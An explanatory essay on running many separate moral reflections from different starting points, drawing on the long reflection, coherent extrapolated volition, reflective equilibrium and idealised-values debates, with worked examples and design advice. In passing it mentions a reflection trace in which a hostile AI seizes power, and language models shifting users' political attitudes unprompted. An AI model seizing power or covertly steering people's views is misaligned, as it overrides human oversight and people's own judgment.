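# Running many parallel moral reflections from different starting points

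## Why moral reflection might be run more than once

Moral reflection is the attempt to improve one's values by learning relevant facts, weighing arguments and settling conflicts among one's own judgments. Most discussions treat it as something a person or a society does once. A small body of philosophical writing, much of it by people concerned with the far future and advanced artificial intelligence, considers doing it many times from different starting points and comparing the results. The concern is that the conclusion of a single reflection may depend on accidents that the person reflecting cannot see.

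Suppose a reader, Anna, reads two books in full before deciding who to leave some money to in her will, and her decision depends on which book she reads first. One book argues that suffering counts the same wherever in the world it occurs. The other argues that people owe most to those with whom they share a life, and that a theory with no room for this is wrong about obligation. If Anna starts with the book on suffering, it persuades her, and she rearranges her other opinions to fit. She then reads the other book as a list of objections that a careful defender could answer, and leaves the money to strangers. If she starts with the book on shared lives, the one on suffering seems to her a clever case for neglecting her sister, and she leaves her sister the money.

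A mild habit of mind is enough to produce this. We can put Anna's leaning on a scale, with positive numbers for strangers and negative numbers for family, and start her at 0. Each book moves an undecided reader by 2 in its own direction. If Anna gives half weight to any argument against the side she currently favours, the first order takes her up to +2 and then back to +1, while the second takes her down to −2 and then back to −1. If she gave every argument full weight, she would finish at 0 both times. The habit is not plainly a vice, because someone who has thought a position through has some reason to expect that the next objection has an answer. It is therefore hard to say which of the two Annas went wrong, or whether either did.

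This is path dependence, in which the conclusion of a reflection varies with the starting point, the framing or the order of the arguments, even though the person eventually covers the same material. Anna's mood on the day she met an argument could have a similar effect. A "run" here means one complete reflection from a fixed starting point to a stated conclusion, called the "endpoint". Path dependence is awkward because it can't be detected within a single run. Anna can give sincere reasons for her will whether she ends at +1 or −1.

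### The long reflection

The same difficulty arises on a much larger scale when a whole civilisation reflects. The "long reflection" is a proposed period in which a secure humanity works out its values before it takes irreversible decisions. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the early statements of the idea. In one, the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, described a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years and suggested that decisions such as spreading to the stars might wait until it ends. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord took up the idea in *The Precipice* (2020). The fullest of the early statements are interviews with William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher. He imagines ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is of value in one interview, and speaks of a million years in another. He points out that either period is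 tiny compared with the billions of years that might follow.

MacAskill wants so much reflection because of past moral errors. His example is Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but defended slavery on the ground that some people's good life required it. If Aristotle could be so wrong, people today are probably making equally serious mistakes. MacAskill therefore argues that humanity should first bring the risk of extinction close to zero, then keep its options open and reflect, without committing in advance to one method of moral reasoning.

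He also hopes to see convergence at the end. If there is a correct moral view, he says, very well-informed people with a vast amount of time ought to converge on it, and if they did not, he would become more suspicious of the idea that there is a fact to find. It is reasonable to treat agreement as evidence, but ten billion people in one debate make only one run, because they read one another's books and inherit one another's questions. Their agreement after ten thousand years might reflect the merits of the winning view, or just which school happened to dominate the universities in the first century of the debate. We couldn't tell which from a single debate, because we wouldn't see how it would have gone if another school had been luckier.

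Moorhouse and MacAskill returned to the hope of agreement in *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay published in August 2025 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They start from the view that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the value humanity could achieve, but argue that people could still reach one by aiming for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are everywhere because engineers aimed at flight. The comparison is helpful, but engineers learn that a design has failed when the aircraft doesn't leave the ground. People reflecting on their values have no such test, and one of the few substitutes is to check whether others who began separately reached the same conclusions.

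The economist Robin Hanson objects to holding a long reflection at all. In a passage quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he warns that people would grow used to a static world of discussion about values. Many would come to see that world as proper and even ideal, and if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. Hanson means this as a reason not to begin, but it also bears directly on path dependence, because in his scenario the reflection changes participants' values for reasons that have little to do with any argument they heard.

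Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, raises a different objection. He thinks most expected future suffering comes from cases where events pass a point of no return, and that few bad outcomes come from careful, well-meaning people who think for a long time and then choose badly. If Gloor is right, improving the method of reflection matters only in futures where somebody careful is in charge. That limits the value of a better method, but it doesn't make a single run more trustworthy in the futures where reflection happens.

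### Extrapolated volition and "spread"

The idea that one mind's reflection might have several endpoints is older than the phrase "long reflection". In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a goal for programmers to give an extremely powerful AI. The AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to who they wish to be, and had developed further together, and it should act where those wishes agree. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, refers to both the wishes and the plan. Yudkowsky meant it as a first step, a way of asking people what they would want done next, and he expected that the answer might replace CEV with something else.

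Yudkowsky's easy case is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Anyone can work out what Fred would want if he knew. In the hard case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question is what he would want the code of a powerful AI to look like. Correcting one belief is no longer enough, because Fred would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky remarks that different "Everett branches" of Fred (the parallel histories into which, on one interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world keeps dividing) would probably write different AIs. All these versions of Fred have the same past until the lessons begin.

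Yudkowsky says a person's extrapolated volition has "spread" where it is unpredictable, intractable or random, so that several outcomes are possible and probable. In his example, someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. He distinguishes spread from "muddle", which is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want the banana if they got it but would complain if they didn't. Muddle can occur within a single outcome, whereas spread requires several possible ones.

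More reflection does not reliably reduce spread. Yudkowsky suggests that a person might be undecided between Detroit and Salt Lake City, while a nicer version of the same person would predictably move to Australia. In that case, extrapolation narrows the possibilities. But it can widen them when someone is unsure what kind of person to become, because that one uncertainty may affect hundreds or millions of later decisions. Only repeated runs, or a very good theory of the mind in question, could establish which case is more common for moral questions.

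Spread within one person differs from disagreement between people. Yudkowsky defines coherence as agreement between many individuals, counted only where each individual's own wish is free of spread and muddle. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that nearly everyone, after full extrapolation, might want not to be turned into paperclips, while no amount of extrapolation would make them agree on pizza toppings. A comparison that used one run per person could not separate spread from disagreement. If Anna and a neighbour finish in different places, there may be a lasting difference between them, or either one may have finished elsewhere on another day.

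Yudkowsky also noticed that the result might depend on where the procedure starts. Different reasonable definitions of "what people would want" might lead to different stable results, or they might all lead to essentially the same one. He suggested that the extrapolation could survey the range of starting definitions to see whether one result stood out as best. If several remained, each best by its own standard, he was content to accept that, so long as the resulting world was good to live in. He was also untroubled that an accident, such as a bird chirping outside the programmers' window, might change the destiny of the species. Others may find this harder to accept, particularly if some of the stable results look terrible by the standards of the others.

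### The proposal

In its simplest form, the proposal is to run moral reflection several times with different starting points, framings and orders of argument. Each run reaches a conclusion without information about the others, and the conclusions are then compared and combined in some way into a decision.

For Anna, one could vary her age when she begins (twenty or fifty), the opening question (what she owes, or what good the money could do) and the order of the two books, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 runs. If the endpoints differ only between the two orders, the reading order explains the difference. If they differ between the ages, thirty more years of life may have taught her something or merely hardened her. The runs should be kept separate because Anna may simply adopt a verdict she hears from another run, and the eight would then provide less information than they seem to. Yudkowsky thought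 it a mistake, though, to extrapolate the person someone would become alone in a padded cell, since much of what makes people better comes from other people. A run can therefore contain a whole society, as long as it has no contact with the other runs.

The results of every run also have to count. Arbital warns about projects that try one definition of CEV after another until they get an answer they like, because the attempt that finally passes is probably the first whose remaining flaws are all hidden. Similarly, someone who repeats a moral reflection and keeps only the most agreeable endpoint has searched for a conclusion they like, and has learned nothing about how much the path of reflection affects where it ends.

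Nobody has carried out the full proposal. The most obvious obstacle is that Anna cannot read a book for the first time twice. Other readers could take the second order in her place, but they would differ from her in many other ways, and it would take many readers for those differences to average out. Writers on the subject therefore often turn to simulated minds, which someone could in principle copy, restart and set on another path. No such copy of a human being exists, but there are partial precedents in experiments where people, and more recently language models, meet the same moral questions in different orders or settle them in separate groups.

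Later writers on extrapolated volition suggested simulating several versions of one person, which would start from different times in that person's life, develop along different lines, and then vote and trade with each other. A commenter on the discussion forum LessWrong applied similar thinking to the long reflection, suggesting that many possible courses of the reflection ("traces") be considered together and vote on which of them are legitimate. The verdict would be a fixed point of some voting scheme, which is roughly a set of weights that stays the same when the traces' votes about each other are counted using those weights. A trace in which a hostile AI seizes power would lose its standing, and preventing the seizure would improve the trace.

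This method uses the runs to grade each other as well as to answer the original question, so it does more than compare endpoints. The difficulty is that a large group of runs that share a mistake could grade each other highly and give low grades to the few that avoided it. The commenter also raises a moral concern. Accurately predicting a long course of human thought may require modelling the thinkers in such detail that they matter morally themselves, in which case running many reflections means creating many people.

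### Runs that scatter and runs that go wrong together

Comparing the endpoints of several runs shows whether they ended in different places because of order, framing or luck. It does not reveal an error that all the runs share. If something they have in common leads them all away from sound values, their endpoints will agree, and an observer with no independent access to the right answer cannot tell this from success.

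Aristotle's case shows the difference. Imagine a hundred reflections on slavery by free, educated men of Athens in his time, each with the arguments in a different order. They might well disagree about who may be enslaved and how a master should behave, and that disagreement would be informative. If all hundred agreed that some people must be slaves so that others can live well, the agreement would say little in favour of the conclusion. Every one of the hundred grew up in a society that ran on slave labour, and every one of them stood to gain from it. Shuffling the arguments leaves that untouched. (Thermometers from a factory that printed the scale two degrees too high behave in the same way: they agree closely with each other and are all wrong.)

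Yudkowsky approaches this problem with a thought experiment in which members of al-Qaeda are writing a powerful AI and are cautious enough to fear mistakes they cannot see. One of them asks what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew in the same position. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless. They need advice general enough to rescue a person from errors so deep that he does not recognise them as errors, and they ought to follow that advice themselves. Their answer is to extrapolate beyond the programmer's present self and to include the whole world, since they could never persuade him to include only Islam.

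That is an argument, with some force, for running reflections from a wider range of starting points. If a few reflections that begin with an enslaved woman from Thrace were added to the Athenian ones, the defence of slavery might no longer be unanimous. The error shared by the first hundred runs would then show up as disagreement in the larger set, where someone could notice it and look for its cause. But this only exposes errors that some of the starting points don't lead to. If every human now alive shares a mistake, or every mind that one method of simulation produces does, further runs of the same kind will repeat it, and the growing number of matching endpoints will make it look better supported.

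## What agreement and disagreement between runs would show

Suppose Anna's eight runs have ended, and six of them favoured leaving the money to strangers. Someone who believes in moral facts may take this as a sign that the strangers have the better claim. Someone who thinks a person's values are whatever they would be after careful reflection may conclude that Anna's are mostly, but not entirely, settled. A sceptic may see eight opinions, which Anna can weigh however she likes. More runs wouldn't end this dispute, because these people all accept the count but disagree about what reflection is supposed to find. It would help to notice this before the runs start, since afterwards people will be tempted to pick the interpretation that suits the answer they prefer.

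### Agreement as evidence of moral truth

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and most also hold that people can discover these truths by thinking. If both claims are right, careful inquirers should tend to agree, as MacAskill argued about the long reflection. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, read the philosopher Michael Smith as making a stronger claim, that moral realism can be true only if rational inquirers would converge on a common moral view.

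The more likely the runs were to agree anyway, the less their agreement supports the realist view that there is a moral truth reflection can find. Suppose, for illustration, that the runs have a 60% chance of agreeing if there is such a truth and a 20% chance if there isn't. If they agree, someone who started at even odds should move to 3 to 1 in favour, or 75%. Disagreement is half as likely if there is such a truth (40% against 80%), so it should lower that person's confidence to about 33%. But if the runs would agree 60% of the time in either case, say because every simulated reader came from the same school, their agreement shouldn't change anyone's confidence.

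It also matters who agrees. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill mention two things that could lead beings with very different starting points to the same moral view. The arguments for the correct view might be much stronger than the arguments for any other, or a good experience might by its nature incline whoever has it to believe that it is good. Either explanation would apply to aliens and AIs as well as to people. They doubt that shared human preferences alone could produce such agreement. So a realist should give more weight to agreement that extends to very unfamiliar minds than to agreement among humans, which might only reflect a common taste.

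A commenter on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) offers an analogy for this view, in which someone has to find the prime factors of a number 2,048 binary digits long. They quickly find 2 and 7, compute for a century without finding another, and guess that what remains is prime. A friend then tells them a further factor, which they check and accept. Finally, a hypnotist tells them that the answer is 2 × 2, and they gratefully accept that too. The best process anyone can think of may still lack a crucial fact, and it has to tell helpful input from harmful input. Another commenter replied that a number's factors don't depend on the method used to find them, whereas many people think reflection produces values, so there is no separate target for it to miss. A realist can accept the analogy as it stands, but anyone can multiply the factors to see that 2 × 2 is wrong, and no one knows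 how to check a moral conclusion that way.

The two runs that left the money to Anna's sister disagree with the majority, so a realist would conclude that at least one side has made a mistake and look for it. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the correct morality may strike most people as weird and unwelcome. Some philosophers think that believing an act is wrong automatically gives a person some motive to avoid it. If so, people may prefer not to learn facts that would push them to act against their own interests. If people can instead hold a moral belief without being motivated by it, they may accept the correct view and carry on as before. A dissenting run may therefore have ended because Anna did not want to hear any more. It counts against the majority only if it considered the decisive argument and rejected it.

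### Reflective equilibrium

Runs of moral reflection need a method, and the one philosophers mention most is reflective equilibrium. John Rawls introduced the term to philosophy in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), though he had recommended essentially the same method earlier (Cath 2016, *Reflective Equilibrium*). Someone using it starts with "considered judgments", which are judgments made in conditions fit for moral deliberation, and looks for general principles that would fit, explain and extend them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise one or the other until the two agree. In the "wide" version, they also consider rival principles and the philosophical arguments for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls proposed the method partly in answer to the worry that what people accept reflects accidents of history and personality.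 A similar worry leads people to consider parallel runs.

Some writers use "equilibrium" to mean the balance a person has reached so far, which the next argument may upset. Others mean a final balance that no further argument could disturb. Researchers can only report the first kind from a real run.

In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath asked whether reflective equilibrium is a good enough method. A group can share an equilibrium only after each member has reached one, but rational people who follow the method flawlessly may reach different ones because they can start from different judgments. One might expect a good method to bring them to the same conclusions. Kelly and McGrath conclude that people should start from all and only the judgments they are justified in holding, rather than from considered judgments. Aristotle had presumably thought about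 slavery calmly and at length, so his defence of it would count as a considered judgment, and someone could build a whole ethics around it while using the method flawlessly.

If Kelly and McGrath are right, agreement between runs is not enough to justify a conclusion, because reflection can only pass on justification that the starting judgments already have. Before reflection starts, somebody must then decide which judgments are justified. *Reflective equilibrium and moral objectivity* (2017) describes a long-standing complaint that the method either leads to relativism or is intuitionism in disguise. The complaint could apply here too. If any starting point is allowed, the result depends on where people happened to begin, but if only some are allowed, the people who choose them seem to be relying on direct moral insight, and the method adds little.

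Baumgaertner and Lassiter think there is a more basic problem than different starting points. In their computer model, simulated agents use reflective equilibrium on their own and compare results only at the end. A case is a string of yes-or-no features, such as YYYN. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the share of features in which another case may differ from the central case and still fall under the principle. Agents also have intuitions about whether to accept or reject some cases. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, an agent can ignore the intuition, change the tolerance, move the central case, or postpone the decision.

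Suppose two agents start with YYYY and a tolerance of one feature in four. Their principle covers 5 of the 16 possible cases: YYYY and the four with a single N. Then they meet NNYY, and both have the intuition that they should accept it. One agent ignores the intuition and still accepts 5 cases. The other raises the tolerance to two features in four, which admits NNYY and the five other cases with two Ns, and now accepts 11. Both followed the method correctly from the same principle and intuition, but they now disagree about six cases.

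Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran communities of ten such agents. When the agents began with different principles, they usually finished in nearly ten different equilibria. A shared starting principle helped them agree, but agents with more intuitions still drifted further apart, because every conflict required another choice. The number of equilibria became small only when agents shared the starting principle, the way of handling conflicts, the ranking of features, the number of intuitions and the order of cases. In another version, agents could find a case intuitively acceptable only if it had a certain feature. This requirement is perhaps the nearest the model comes to a moral fact that everyone can dimly sense. It helped the agents agree only when they had intuitions about no more than about a tenth of the cases.

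These results probably overstate how far real reflections would diverge. Once an agent in the model has accepted or rejected a case, it never reopens the question, so early accidents have permanent effects. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose this rule because it guarantees that every agent reaches some equilibrium, but it may well make a shared one harder to reach. They also count two equilibria as different if the principles differ at all, even if the agents would agree about most cases. Still, the model shows that disagreement does not prove that someone reasoned badly or began with different values. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that where real communities do agree, contact between their members explains much of the agreement. For example, a teacher tells students which verdict on a thought experiment most philosophers accept, and the students adjust their intuitions. Separate runs would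 have no such contact, so they should agree less often than philosophers do, and their agreement would be more informative.

### Under-defined values

Lukas Gloor rejects moral realism and gives agreement a larger role than realists do. He says the only way he knows to identify a person's "true values" is as the values in the broad basin of attraction of moral reflection, done in the way the person would most endorse. A basin of attraction is a set of starting points from which a process ends in the same place, as marbles released anywhere inside a bowl settle at the bottom. If nearly all of Anna's runs arrive at the same values, then on this account those are her true values, and it makes no sense to ask whether the runs found the right ones. If there is no such basin, her true values are under-defined.

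Gloor develops the idea of under-defined values in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*. A person has under-defined values if nobody could identify a unique set of values as theirs, even knowing everything about their beliefs and psychology. Values can be under-defined to different degrees, and in two ways. Some people would learn all there is to learn and still feel undecided, which a single run could reveal. Others would finish each run with firm convictions, but small changes in how the reflection went would lead to different convictions, so detecting this would take repeated runs.

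Gloor compares possible moral views to a landscape in fog, where each mountain is a coherent and complete morality. If the fog clears and everyone sees one unmistakable mountain, moral realism is true. If there are several mountains, it makes no sense to ask which is correct, but a person can still climb one of them. Similarly, someone who wants to be athletic may train for the marathon while knowing that a sprinter is athletic too. So divergence between the runs need not paralyse Anna or show that her choice doesn't matter.

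Because Gloor counts universal agreement about the mountain as realism, he and a realist might make the same prediction about every run. But the realist thinks all the runs could agree and still be wrong, while Gloor thinks this could happen only if something went wrong in how the runs were carried out. He gives many ways it might. One is a sweet so delicious that people would give up all their other values to eat more of it. From the inside, eating it might feel like being convinced by a moral argument. If every run came across the sweet, they would all end in the same place, but Gloor clearly doesn't want to call the result anybody's true values. The condition that people reflect as they would most endorse is meant to exclude such cases. To apply it, someone must decide which runs went wrong before agreement among the others can define anything.

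When good runs diverge, Gloor thinks more reflection of the same kind may not help. At some point the person has to either form convictions, by committing to certain principles or ways of reasoning, or accept that their values will stay partly open. He sees nothing wrong with leaving them open if the person knows what they are doing. He does see a problem when people put off forming convictions because they assumed they would eventually find an answer through reflection, and would have approached it differently had they known they might not.

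### Can anything say which reflection counts?

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines a view he had more or less held himself, that things are valuable for a person because an idealised version of that person would value them. His doubts begin with Clippy, an imaginary robot that maximises paperclips. If Clippy's programmers wrote its goal into a slot in its machinery, anyone could make it cleverer and then check the slot to see whether the goal had changed. Humans have no such slot, only a tangle of desires, judgments and habits that the idealisation is supposed to turn into values. So nobody can test a procedure by checking whether it kept the person's values intact. Something else has to determine which procedure is right, and Carlsmith considers three candidates.

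The most attractive standard is full information, because someone who knows everything relevant has nothing more to learn from the world, and it seems reasonable to defer to them. But full information does not remove path dependence, because two versions of Joe Carlsmith could still learn everything in different orders. Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that the novel would work on them too may call it brainwashing, but after reading it they would call it an insight. The facts don't settle whether an ideal reader reads this novel, or how much weight to give a simple theory against a strong intuition. If people can't work out what to want for its own sake from a few facts about the world, learning the rest won't help.

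It is also unclear who the fully informed person would be. Joe Carlsmith supposes that being fully informed would take a brain the size of a galaxy, and imagines this "galaxy Joe" recommending a universe of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, for reasons the present Joe can't follow. The present Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies. He has no obvious way to tell whether galaxy Joe sees something precious or has gone wrong.

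Letting people reflect in whatever way they now prefer has several problems. They may be torn about which method to use, and their choice may vary with trivial things like the weather or what they had for breakfast. The proposal also gives preferences about method authority over all other preferences, and it isn't clear why Anna's wish to be consistent should be able to overrule her love for her sister. Finally, it leaves no room for mistakes about method, although some people would willingly choose methods that lock in their present errors.

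The remaining candidate is the method that the idealised self would choose, which is circular. Carlsmith compares it to defining the best voting procedure as the one that would win a vote under the best voting procedure. A weaker requirement is that a person who has been through the method approves of it. This is far too easy to meet, because whoever brainwashes a man into maximising paperclips can also make him believe that the brainwashing enlightened him. The same problem affects parallel runs, where it is natural to check a run by asking the person at the end whether they are happy with how it went. The worst runs could easily pass that check.

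Adding supervisors leads to a regress. Suppose ten copies of Joe Carlsmith think for a thousand years and take no step unless ten more copies approve it after thinking about it for another thousand years. Carlsmith immediately asks why not use a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another layer of copies to check the checkers, and it feels to him like a game of naming the largest number.

He distinguishes this problem from those of limited computing power and of finding a process better than one's present self. It arises because the output is supposed to constitute the truth about value, so any possible improvement in the process casts doubt on the result. The regress is therefore much more damaging to some uses of parallel runs than to others. A realist who treats the runs as imperfect instruments can stop checking when more checks aren't worth the effort. Somebody who wants the runs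 to define Anna's values can't justify stopping as easily, although Gloor can reply that he only needs a rough definition and accepts that values may have vague boundaries.

Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are advisers. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his own idealised self might be someone like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can refuse to follow that self, even if every good procedure leads to it, because the friend can treat what he would become under certain conditions as one more fact to respond to. Unanimous runs would therefore have no more formal authority over Anna than divided ones, though she might well find them harder to ignore.

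This gives the decision back to people, but it is less clear what would make it a good one. Carlsmith admits he has no worked-out account of how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary. Anna has also read certain books in a certain order, so her choice among her advisers could depend on the same kind of accidents that made the runs suspect.

### How much agreement would be enough

Even if idealised selves never settle on one view, they may agree about what to reject. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his possible selves would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as possible. Torturing cats would be a mistake for him, because none of his remotely plausible selves favours it. Similarly, people who can't agree on a voting procedure can still all reject one that makes everybody lose horribly. The commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* also holds that a sound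 reflection should reject slavery and avoid cults, though its exact degree of libertarianism may not matter.

Agreement is useful when someone is about to do something that all the runs reject. All eight of Anna's runs would presumably refuse to burn the money, but she hardly needed them to rule that out. The runs would be much more useful to a person or civilisation with a comfortable practice that no reflective version of itself could defend. The condition "remotely plausible" raises a milder form of the earlier problem, because someone has to decide which selves to exclude, such as those hypnotised into cruelty. People with very different views of ethics could probably agree on most of those exclusions.

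The Forethought essay gives reasons to think that this much agreement would still leave most of the value of the future in dispute. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. They expect that each person could then run billions of reflections, each simulating millions of years of thought from a different starting point. The full proposal would then be practical, but they still don't expect people to converge.

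Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people with quite different ultimate values already agree about a good deal partly because health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology lets people pursue their ultimate values directly, a life designed for the greatest pleasure may look nothing like a life designed to satisfy the most preferences. Social pressure also hides differences. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president said he had received a revelation after years of pressure from the federal government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. After AGI, people could also alter their own natures and take advice from AIs with different training and personalities, which would give them many more ways to diverge.

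The essay describes moral reflection as partly a random walk. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction will still be near each other, but after a hundred miles they may not be. In the mathematical version, the expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves people ten times as far apart on average. This model explains how today's agreement could be shallow, but it isn't independent evidence that the agreement is shallow, because it assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. Even a weak, steady pull towards one place would eventually stop the distance from growing.

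Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument from detail is stronger. Suppose two people both end up as classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible. They still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including many that nobody has ever had. If there are no moral facts, it is hard to see why separate reflections would give the same answers. People may also reflect by different rules, such as how far they are willing to move from their original intuitions. Some readers of the essay replied that after reflection they would want other people to get what those people want. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this prediction to a six-year-old's certainty that a classmate will be a best friend forever.

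How much these differences matter depends on whether Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that most of the achievable value lies in a narrow range of futures. For example, three runs might end in three detailed moral views. By the standards of each view, its own ideal future scores 100, the ideals of the other two score 2, and a future of mass torture scores −100. All three runs reject the torture, which protects everyone from the worst outcome, but 98 points still depend on which view is put into practice. If each view's ideal scored 90 by the standards of the others, only 10 points would depend on that choice, and rough agreement would be nearly as good as complete agreement. Trade between supporters of the three views might also recover part of the loss. So before anyone calls a set of endpoints convergent, they should ask how much value would be lost because of the remaining differences.

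| Result | View | What it suggests | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs agree | Moral realist | The shared answer is more likely to be true | Add runs by very different minds and look for other causes of the agreement |
| Runs agree | Gloor | The shared answer is what the person values, if the runs went well | Check the runs for traps, then act on the answer |
| Runs agree | Carlsmith | The advisers are unanimous, but the person may still refuse | Decide whether to trust them |
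| Runs disagree | Moral realist | Some runs are mistaken, or there may be no truth that reflection can find | Find where the runs parted and look for an error |
| Runs disagree | Gloor | The person's values are under-defined on this question | Form a conviction, or knowingly leave the question open |
| Runs disagree | Carlsmith | The advisers are divided | Rule out what all of them reject, then choose |

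## Setting up the runs

Nobody can design the runs well before deciding what they want to learn. Anna may want to know whether her will depends on which of two books she read first, and for that she needs many runs by one mind. A government thinking about settling other planets may want to know whether people who share none of its assumptions would object, which requires runs by very different minds. Whoever designs the runs should also fix the design before any endpoint comes in, because someone who changes the readers, the reading list or the length of the runs after seeing some results can easily steer the rest, even without meaning to.

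### Who reflects

Copies of one person give the cleanest comparison. If two copies of Anna share every memory until they start reading the same two books in different orders, and they reach different conclusions, the cause is either the order or chance. A third copy that repeats the first one's order helps to tell which. Anna can learn from her copies how much her conclusions depend on the path she took, but very little about whether she started from good views, because the copies share her blind spots. If she grew up believing that fish feel nothing, and neither book mentions fish, every copy will fail to consider fish.

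A random sample of humanity shows where people in general would end up, which matters if the decision belongs to humanity. But it easily misses small groups. A sample of a hundred people has only about a 10% chance of including anyone from a group that makes up one person in a thousand. The organisers of citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study a public question and recommend an answer, often draw lots within categories such as age, region and existing opinion, so that each category is represented in proportion to its size. However, a very small group's share of a hundred seats still rounds to zero. Another problem is that if each person reflects only once, a difference between two endpoints may come from the people or from the paths their reflection took. Those organising the runs can assign the paths by lot and recruit enough people for personal differences to average out. Running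 each person several times would be better, but that requires simulation.

The best way to expose an assumption that most people share is to look for people who don't share it. A lottery among Athenian citizens would never have drawn the enslaved woman from Thrace, so somebody would have had to invite her. But if seven out of ten people invited for their differences agree, it doesn't follow that 70% of humanity would, because the figure depends on how many of each kind the organiser invited. This becomes a problem as soon as anyone wants to hold a vote. The organiser also has to guess which differences matter. Someone who has never thought about disability may pick ten able-bodied people from ten countries and ten religions.

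A designer with access to simulation could combine these approaches by choosing ten people who differ from one another and taking each through the arguments in ten different orders, for a hundred runs in total. Differences among one person's ten endpoints would then come from the order of the arguments or from chance, while differences between the ten people's averages would come mostly from where they started.

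### What varies between runs

Starting values differ between people, but a designer can also vary them within one person, for instance by starting one run from Anna's values at twenty and another from her values at fifty. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor lists other judgment calls that anyone planning a reflection has to make. One of the hardest is whether the person should reflect alone or with others. A person who reflects alone for years may become lonely and bored, and may settle on a view just to be finished. Friends would help with that, but people sympathise with the values of those they love and like to say things that impress them. Gloor cites Wei Dai's remark that human discussion is closely tied to competition, such as the wish to seem clever or loyal. Reflection without competition might be more honest, but it might also drift towards values so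 extreme that nobody could live by them in ordinary circumstances.

Gloor also worries about comfort. In the setting he imagines, the outside world is on pause and nobody in the setting is ill or poor. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares has written that desperation about the world's problems is part of why people devote their lives to solving them. Someone who reflects in a quiet house by a lake may therefore care more about designing a utopia and less about preventing misery than they would in a hospital ward. Neither is obviously the right place to think about ethics, which is a good reason to use both.

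Framing covers the opening question and the wording of any help Anna gets along the way. Gloor doubts that an AI adviser could be fully neutral, since something has to determine how it phrases things. Conversations with current language models shift people's political attitudes, even when nobody has told the models to persuade. Using the same adviser throughout may bias every run in the same direction, so the adviser should vary as well.

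More time lets a person catch mistakes, but it also gives them more chances to make new ones. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection*, a blog essay in favour of careful planning before humanity spreads through space, objects that any step of reasoning may be wrong, so long chains of thought need checking against the world. If each step is 99% reliable, a chain of a hundred steps has only a 37% chance of containing no error. Parallel runs offer some protection, because people who make mistakes at different steps will tend to reach different conclusions, and someone comparing those conclusions can notice the difference. It would also be worth letting some runs last a month, some a year and some ten years, to see whether the conclusions are still changing.

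The stopping rule can change the result more than one might expect. On the scale from earlier, either book moves Anna by 2 if she reads it while undecided, and she ends at +1 or −1 after reading both. If she instead stops as soon as her leaning reaches 2 in either direction, because she then feels sure, every run ends after one book, at +2 or −2. The distance between the endpoints doubles from 2 to 4, although neither Anna nor the books have changed. Requiring her to finish the reading list avoids this, but only works where there is a list. A fixed period treats everyone alike but stops some people while they are still changing their minds. Gloor adds that very open-minded reflection may never stop by itself. Whichever rule is used, it would help to record whether each person felt finished when the run ended.

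If starting values, framing, order, company, time and stopping rule each have two settings, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Running all of them puts each setting in 32 runs, one for each combination of the other five features. Changing one feature at a time from a standard run takes only seven runs, but would miss effects that appear only in combination, such as a reading order that matters only to people who reflect alone.

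### Sampling the orders

Two books can be read in two orders, and a designer can use both. Ten arguments have 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders, and twenty have more than two billion billion. Nobody will run them all, so the designer has to choose which orders to use.

Drawing the order of the arguments at random works well with thousands of runs. With a hundred, each of the ten arguments will open ten runs on average, but one could easily open six and another fourteen. If people are especially influenced by the first argument they hear, as Anna is, the average endpoint will shift towards the arguments that happened to come first more often.

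A Latin square removes the luck. This is a grid in which each item occurs once in every row and once in every column, so if the rows are runs and the columns are positions, each argument appears once in each position. For ten arguments, ten runs are enough. The easiest way to build one is to move the first argument to the end each time (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC), but then B comes straight after A in three of the four runs and A never comes straight after B. If A makes readers suspicious of whatever follows, B will suffer for it nearly every time. A better square for four arguments looks like this:

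| Run | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

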